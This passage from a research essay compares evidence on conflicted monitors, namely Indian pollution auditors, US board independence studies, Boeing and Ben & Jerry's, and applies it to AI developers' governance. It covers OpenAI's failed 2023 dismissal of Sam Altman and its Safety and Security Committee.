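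Adams and Ferreira's claim about disclosure needs evidence on what managers tell their boards. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors about their Dual Roles*, used a large survey of directors to examine whether a board's advisory role encourages the chief executive to share information with it. Managers and overseers at AI developers each know when they first learned of a serious safety incident, so researchers could also test the claim by comparing those dates. If strict overseers regularly hear later than friendly ones about similar incidents, that would support the theory.

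The claim that a broad duty can justify any decision is the hardest to test, because every decision is consistent with it. A court ruling that a PBC's directors had struck an unacceptable balance between objectives would weaken the claim. Overseers could also make it testable by writing down, before a release, whose losses they count and what probability of harm would lead them to delay. Outsiders could then compare what the overseers wrote with what they did.

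## What has been measured about conflicted monitors in other industries?

There are too few AI developers to compare their overseers statistically, but economists have measured how monitors with conflicts of interest behave in other industries. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India. Studies of American boards cover more organisations but give weaker evidence about cause and effect. The histories of Boeing and Ben & Jerry's give more detail about how monitoring can fail, though each covers only one company.

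### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, much as companies elsewhere hire the firms that check their accounts. As safeguards, auditors can't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and they can lose their certification if they file false reports. But factories were paying about $480 for an audit when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

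Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories required to submit audits in two regions and randomly chose about half for the new arrangement. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced and re-measured a fifth of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

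Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit when someone else re-measured | about 56% | about 62% |
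| False reports of compliance | about 29% | about 5% |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 73% of factories had airborne dust and soot just below the legal limit. Re-measurements found only 19% just below the limit and 59% above it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because a very low reading might look suspicious.

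Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories that no longer chose or paid them and where someone else checked their work. The same firms reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so the experiment didn't just attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

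Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator penalized factories. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power less than 10% of the time when pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed a factory's behavior mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, because random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-measuring all began together. Duflo and colleagues thought that some of them would fail alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win business even if the fee came from a central pool. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the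 new arrangement then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

Two years is also short, and the people re-measuring might eventually have started colluding with the auditors, as the auditors had with the factories. About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit, even though the penalty could be closure. There were signs that the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to submit one under the old arrangement, which is a problem for any audit system that a company can avoid.

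### Rules that made boards more independent

It's hard to measure whether independent directors monitor better, because they aren't assigned to boards at random. Directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join companies that already watch their managers closely. A simple comparison would then make the directors appear responsible for monitoring that began before they joined.

Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, avoided part of this problem by studying a change in stock exchange rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and only independent directors on their nominating, pay and audit committees. Many companies already complied, so Guo and Masulis could compare them with companies that had to change.

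The study followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and measured monitoring by how much more likely a board was to force out its chief executive after poor results than after good ones. Before the rules, at companies without an independent majority, a fall in stock returns from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a forced departure by 1.5 percentage points. After the rules, this increase grew by 2.4 points more at those companies than at companies that had complied all along. The effect was similar with operating earnings instead of stock returns.

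Making the nominating committee fully independent had an effect on dismissals of about 2 percentage points, even where the board already had an independent majority. Guo and Masulis found a larger effect at companies where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Changes to the audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals. These results support Hermalin and Weisbach's idea that managers weaken a board by influencing who joins it. They also make Anthropic's decision to put its president on the nominating committee look more harmful to oversight.

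The companies that had to change were smaller and had more volatile share prices than the others. Guo and Masulis matched similar companies and accounted for differences that stay constant over time, but they couldn't match companies on characteristics they couldn't observe. They cite a study by Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013), which instead used differences in how many potential directors live near each company and similarly found that board independence made dismissals more responsive to performance. That study left out the largest companies, which can recruit directors from anywhere.

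### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, called directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, because the chief executive had probably helped choose them. Among companies in the S&P 500 and the equivalent indexes of medium-sized and small companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

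When the share of co-opted directors (those who joined after the chief executive) rose by one standard deviation, the link between poor performance and the chief executive's forced departure weakened by about two-thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay did not depend more on results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. The share of formally independent directors explained little of this. The share who had also joined before the chief executive explained more, but only about a third of directors met both conditions.

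The study used a crude measure of forced departures, counting any chief executive who left before the age of 60. To separate cause from effect, it also used the stock exchanges' new rules, which required companies without enough independent directors to appoint new ones. Those directors counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office when they joined. Coles and colleagues concluded that this rise in co-option weakened monitoring, while Guo and Masulis concluded that the rules strengthened it.

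Both findings could be right, because Coles and colleagues held the share of independent directors constant in their main analysis, whereas Guo and Masulis measured the overall effect of the rules. Replacing a manager with an outsider may improve a board, but by less than it would if the outsider owed nothing to the chief executive. Still, the two papers studied many of the same companies over the same period and disagree about the direction of the effect, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either estimate.

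Later work mostly supports the view that co-opted directors protect chief executives. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, which found that co-opted directors make a chief executive's dismissal less likely. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, which make it harder for a takeover to remove a poor manager. Indirect evidence comes from *CEO-Board Dynamics*, which reports that share prices tended to rise when powerful chief executives died in office. This suggests that investors thought the boards should have replaced them earlier.

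Researchers disagree more about whether this protection is bad. *The bright side of co-opted boards* also found that dismissals depended less on performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors, but argued that this promotes innovation because managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. But *The effect of co-opted directors on firm risk during a stressful time* found that companies with more co-opted directors had significantly lower risk in the 2008 financial crisis, which it attributed to managers' natural caution.

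These results are consistent with each other if a co-opted board mainly lets the chief executive do what he wants. At an AI developer, such a board might let a cautious chief executive spend heavily on safety even when investors complain, but it would be much less useful for restraining a reckless one.

The measure of co-option works badly for companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive since it began, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including those the LTBT elected. A director's start date is only a rough guide to how much influence he had over the appointment, which is the thing that matters.

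### Friends of the chief executive

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, studied social ties between directors and chief executives at the hundred largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. These ties included a shared university, military service, home region or mutual acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent. When directors with close social ties to the chief executive were not counted as independent, only 62% were.

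Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance. But this is a correlation among very large companies, and boards that avoid appointing the chief executive's friends may also be stricter for other reasons.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, isolated the effect better by using board changes caused by a director's death or retirement, which usually have little to do with how well the board monitors. They found that ties between directors and chief executives lowered a company's value, especially when it had few other checks on management, and that companies with more of these ties made more bad acquisitions.

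Many people who understand advanced AI have worked together, studied together or invested in the same companies. An AI developer that excluded everyone with a social tie to its managers might struggle to find directors who could understand a safety report, a drawback that neither study measured.

### Boeing: a board with no route for bad news

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that they had failed in their duty to monitor the company. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead, and her opinion describes the board's oversight in unusual detail.

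No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but it concentrated on financial risk. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety, and no rule required managers to report to it about safety. Employees who raised safety concerns inside the company had no way to get them to the directors. Managers decided what went into their reports to the board, and those reports covered production and sales much more than aircraft safety.

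The directors did not discuss the first crash until more than three weeks later, on an optional phone call. According to the opinion, they treated the crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

Nearly all of Boeing's directors passed the stock exchange's test of independence. But managers controlled the information, so the board had only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over the aircraft, meaning the right to make decisions without effective control over them.

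A judge deciding whether to let a lawsuit proceed has to accept the plaintiffs' version of events if it is reasonable. The directors settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the stockholders' account was true. The case also can't show that a safety committee would have prevented the crashes, because the committee might have received the same reassuring reports. Boeing created one in 2019, and in January 2024 a panel still blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

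OpenAI and Anthropic already have the safety committees that Boeing lacked. For them, the more useful question from the Boeing case is whether an engineer's warning could reach those committees if her managers disagreed with it.

### Ben & Jerry's: a protected mission inside a commercial parent

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for a reported $326 million. As a condition of the sale, Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Unlike the boards in the statistical studies, this one had a job deliberately separate from making money.

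For about two decades, any disagreements between Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's stayed private. Then in 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold the Unilever shares in their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent.

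The dispute then spread to control of Ben & Jerry's itself. The company and its independent board have been fighting Unilever in a federal court in New York since 2024. Unilever added to the conflict by removing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The spin-off gave the independent board a different parent company, though Unilever kept a 19.9% stake.

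By 1 January 2026 Magnum had removed all the independent directors, leaving only the chief executive and one director appointed by Unilever, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Magnum disputes the word "removed" and argues that the directors had become ineligible, some because they had exceeded term limits and others because of alleged misconduct. Either way, the board lost nearly everyone whose job was to disagree with the parent company.

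Money also became a source of pressure when Magnum stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on contributions from the brand. The foundation then joined the lawsuit, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

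The independent board's side has since lost ground in court. On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). A week later, co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the fight was about whether the company would keep taking stands that not everybody agrees with (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused the board's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The remaining claims in the lawsuit could still change the outcome.

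### Fried's warning for AI developers

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think AI developers should worry about "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their paper and includes an interview with Fried.

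Fried doesn't think OpenAI's restructuring solved the problem. He says the OpenAI Foundation's directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but their successors might, and they face few more constraints than the 2023 board did. He prefers Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of its investors can end the LTBT and remove the directors it elected. He thinks trustees who know this will back down before investors become too angry, so they can influence the company without provoking a fight they would lose.

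Some of the fall in Unilever's share price after the Ben & Jerry's announcement about Israel would probably have happened anyway, which weakens the evidence that the Ben & Jerry's directors harmed investors. The shares fell 8% in the week after the announcement and by more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also warned that week that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins, and near the end of the six months it made an unpopular bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

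Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what would have happened without them. They failed over Israel, and the board has now lost almost all its independent members. But an ordinary Unilever subsidiary might have dropped its political campaigns soon after 2000. If the independent board kept them going for two decades, it may have done quite well by its own standards.

Investors' power to end the trust would probably stop trustees from making eccentric decisions, but it could also stop them from blocking a very profitable model that was dangerous to the public. Investors who counted only the company's losses could remove trustees who refused to release it.

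Anthropic's trustees have one advantage over the Ben & Jerry's directors, because the LTBT elects a majority of the board that oversees all of Anthropic. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's had a veto, but the parent company ran the business, controlled its money and could replace its chief executive. Fried accepts that the LTBT arrangement is untested, and he and Reiter found only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, too few to show which details matter.

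### How far the results carry over to AI

The Gujarat experiment worked partly because other people could repeat the auditors' measurements. An auditor visited each factory three times a year and took about seven readings per visit. If she falsified 29% of her readings and someone re-measured a fifth of them, she could expect about one false reading per factory to be caught each year, which would soon give a regulator a record to judge her by.

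Disasters from AI would be too rare for that kind of record, since even a careless board could easily go a decade without one. It would be easier to check how honestly a developer reports its own safety tests. A second team could repeat some of them without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and compare the results. This part of the experiment seems most likely to work for AI. But everyone in Gujarat measured the same pollutants against a legal limit. A safety test is only indirect evidence of what an AI model will do when millions of people use it, so a developer could report every result truthfully and still release something dangerous.

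The board studies apply less well to AI developers, because they measured whether directors protected stockholders. A board that fires its chief executive quickly after a bad year has done its job by that standard. At an AI developer, the same strictness might encourage the chief executive to release a model early to avoid a bad year. A more independent board could therefore make safety worse if its directors mostly watch revenue and the share price, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

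Pollution is a better comparison in this respect, since much of the harm falls on people who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Better audits helped them because a regulator received the reports and could shut the factory down. If an AI developer's auditors report only to its board, the people at risk depend on directors who may consider only the company's losses.

None of these studies tested whether overseers monitor safety better when they have no other objective. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, whose job was to report pollution accurately under both arrangements. The stock exchange rules changed who sat on boards and who nominated them, but did not change directors' duties. Ben & Jerry's is the only case here in which some directors had a separate mission to protect, and it offers more evidence on whether such directors can survive a conflict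 with the company's owners than on how well they monitor managers.

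## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. The board owed its duty to a mission rather than to investors, and it had all the legal power it needed to remove him. No other AI developer has had as public a test of whether such a board can control management.

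### A board that answered only to itself

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to benefit humanity. It later decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a for-profit company under the charity's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times their money for the first investors, and the charity would get anything above that.

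Everyone who bought or received a stake agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's operating agreement, which puts the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

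So the directors didn't have to balance the mission against profit, though a mission this broad still gave them a mixed mandate.

The board also answered only to itself, and a majority of directors could add or remove a director, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from the time. Delaware's attorney general could enforce the directors' duty to the charity's purpose, but investors and employees had no vote. Law professor Ellen Aprill wrote that protecting the charity's purposes would depend on how the directors carried out their duties.

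In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. None of these three held shares in OpenAI.

Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier that year. Their departures reduced the board from nine members to six, so removing Altman took four votes instead of five. In a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 for a lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it hadn't seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

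By his account, the board's power to dismiss Altman was of little use for most of that year because of who sat on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that a successful chief executive will gradually fill a board with friends. OpenAI's board instead became more willing to act because friendly directors left and nobody replaced them, which was largely luck.

### What the directors said they had not been told

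Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk owns a competitor, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from the board (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). His lawyers had good reason to make Altman look dishonest, as did OpenAI's lawyers to make the old board look careless. A federal jury in California ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but it wasn't deciding whether the board had been right about Altman.

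Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She said no single incident led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, 2026).

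Mira Murati, chief technology officer in 2023, made the allegation most directly related to safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If she is right, an internal safety check was at risk, and the directors could easily have missed this because they relied on managers to tell them.

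Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, had testified that he lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he didn't know what they had said but didn't agree with it (The Mendocino Voice). He also criticised how the board had removed him and said there had been "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

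Other complaints come from interviews and books rather than sworn testimony. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. An older complaint appears in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about the book, some of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI felt in 2019 that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. Their complaint resembles what the directors said later, but the article is a secondhand summary of a book that relies on people's memories.

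### The case the board assembled

Sutskever brought his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, by disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

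Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and some of the claims were third-hand. According to the memo, for example, Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also covered the dispute over the safety board, apparently in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether that model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

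He hadn't spoken to the other people named in these episodes and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but he didn't know whether they had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he hadn't learned any facts about the safety-board dispute that changed his view.

The allegations may still be true. Murati repeated the allegation about the safety board under oath, describing a conversation she had taken part in. But the directors had less evidence to show a sceptical employee or investor than 52 pages would suggest. They also couldn't publish the screenshots without exposing Murati, whom they were about to put in charge of the company.

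### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and Sutskever told him that he was fired, according to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Hao's book. OpenAI (2023) then announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

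The board also removed Brockman as chair but said he would stay at the company. Brockman hadn't known what the other directors were planning, and he quit that day. By evening, three more people had reportedly left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)).

At a meeting the weekend after Altman's removal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme cases in which that was true, but he didn't think this was one of them.

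Sutskever also described a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose managers would have taken over. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

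Murati, meanwhile, was campaigning to bring Altman back. She testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for its reasons, but also that he was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

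On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Nearly all of them signed it. Gioino puts the workforce at 770 and Good Morning America at 800. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. If most of the staff left, investors would have little reason to pay that price.

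On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Brockman also got his job back, but neither man had yet regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers, and that Microsoft had been ready to welcome everyone if he couldn't return.

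### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and in December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected the dismissal to ease problems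 within management and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company.

That is hard to reconcile with the board's original claim of a "deliberative review process", although WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. The directors could have deliberated for weeks without investigating much, and Sutskever's testimony suggests they did something like this.

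The same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It added three directors and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. On a call with reporters, Taylor said WilmerHale had found that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024)).

OpenAI never published the full report. The summary records that the board lost trust in Altman, but not whether the board was right to. It contains no direct finding on whether he misled the directors, and it doesn't describe which allegations the lawyers tested or what they concluded about each.

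The two men who supervised the review had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. If WilmerHale had found that Altman should have stayed fired, the two men would have had to reopen the crisis they had just settled. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, and the review found that the old board had acted within its powers. But OpenAI released only a summary of the review, which is weaker evidence than a report that outsiders could check.

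### Staff and investors could leave

The best explanation for the board's reversal is that the employees it needed could leave. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But once Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, the board risked being left in control of a company with almost no employees.

Employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Some admired Altman, many must have found the dismissal baffling, and signing gets easier once most of one's colleagues have signed. Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI, yet he voted for the dismissal, and he testified that the day after, he wasn't concerned about losing his equity. We can't tell from the letter alone how many people would have signed if they had owned no shares. But the share sale and the threat to leave both added to the pressure to reinstate Altman,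 and another employer was ready to hire the employees who left.

OpenAI's designers had tried to stop financial interests from overriding its mission. They kept the independent directors free of such interests and made employees and investors agree in writing that the mission came first. But employees and investors still had conflicts of interest. The agreement only limited what shareholders could demand from the company, and it didn't oblige anyone to keep working there.

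An overseer with a mixed mandate will find this kind of pressure especially hard to resist because it can also be an argument about the mission. If OpenAI had to survive to benefit humanity, keeping Altman was good for the mission, whatever he had told the board. Toner could reply that a destroyed company was better than one that had abandoned its purpose. The directors could not settle the disagreement by consulting the charity's stated purpose.

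A safety-only mandate would have ruled out arguments about revenue and the company's value, but it might not have changed the result. If most of OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they could have kept building similar models under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission. A director who cared only about safety might reasonably have preferred Altman at OpenAI, with some oversight, to Altman at Microsoft with less.

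### The directors were badly prepared

Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Although he worked with employees every day, he hadn't expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. The directors also chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and gave the public only one vague sentence about Altman's conduct.

The board might have prepared better by finding a successor who agreed to serve, writing an account of specific incidents, having a second person confirm the main claims, and calling Microsoft and senior staff just before the announcement. Some employees might then have waited to hear more before signing, and the directors could at least have argued for patience.

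The directors had reason to keep their inquiry secret, however, because Altman ran the company, knew its investors and had influence over most of the people they would have needed to interview. A longer inquiry would have been more thorough but also more likely to leak. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that the evidence Murati provided mostly confuses her own story. Murati was the board's main source and still campaigned for Altman's return, so a longer explanation might not have persuaded people who had seen none of the evidence.

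This explanation applies to any board, whatever its mandate. A board that answered only for safety would also need lawyers, a successor and a record of the facts before it dismissed a popular chief executive.

### Managers controlled the information

Many of the board's mistakes began with its dependence on managers for information, which can shift a board's real authority to the managers it oversees. The directors learned about the company's most important product launch from social media. They got detailed evidence about Altman only because two senior executives decided to provide it, and they seem to have had no staff of their own to check it.

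But the board's lack of information better explains why its case was weak than why it gave in. By 17 November the directors knew enough to lose confidence in Altman. They mainly lacked evidence that would convince other people, and by Monday most employees had signed a letter threatening to resign. An overseer with investigators and a right to see documents would have started the week in a stronger position, but might still have faced the same threat.

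### Was the dispute about safety?

Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly drove the dismissal in part, and law professor Jesse Fried treats it as an attempt to make OpenAI safer, but WilmerHale found otherwise. Toner's testimony, as reported, concerned honesty and oversight, while Sutskever's memo was largely about how Altman treated his executives. None of the testimony describes the board trying to stop a particular model.

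The distinction isn't clean, though. If Murati's account is right, Altman was misleading about a safety check. A board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety or anything else. The directors made roughly this point in their announcement, where they complained that his lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". It seems fairest to call the dispute one about oversight that had implications for safety.

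That limits what the episode can show about mandates. The directors never had to decide whether to block a profitable but dangerous release, so it is unknown whether they would have. Employees might also have accepted a vote against one model, since it would have affected them much less than losing their chief executive.

The directors' broad mandate made their motives harder to read. They could dismiss Altman for any reason connected with the mission, so outsiders had to guess whether the cause was a dangerous model, a financial problem or a personal quarrel. If a safety committee stopped a release, outsiders would at least know that the decision was about safety, and the committee could publish the test result that worried it.

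Fried argues that the attempt to remove Altman backfired, pointing out that he is still there and that several safety-minded directors and researchers have left. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. But the people who knew the episode best don't seem to have admired OpenAI's governance structure afterwards. Gioino notes that when Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies, neither gave a separate body the power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission.

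## Does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversee the company independently?

Since the 2023 crisis, OpenAI has relied on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to oversee safety. The committee can stop a single model without dismissing anyone, so using that power should provoke less resistance than the old board's removal of Sam Altman did. The committee originally included Altman, and it now has strong formal powers that two state attorneys general can enforce. But it works in private, and what outsiders know about it comes mostly from court testimony, critics and a few short statements by OpenAI.

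### From an advisory panel to a committee of directors

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled an earlier safety team only weeks before. That team, Superalignment, had worked on the most extreme dangers from AI, and both its leaders had resigned, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

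The new committee had nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Altman. The other five ran research, safety or security teams at OpenAI. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company, and Altman was the boss of the other five employees. The committee first had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

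In September 2024, after that review, OpenAI turned the SSC into a committee of outside directors. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee. When Obsolete asked why for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI declined to comment. Managers now had to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until they were satisfied.

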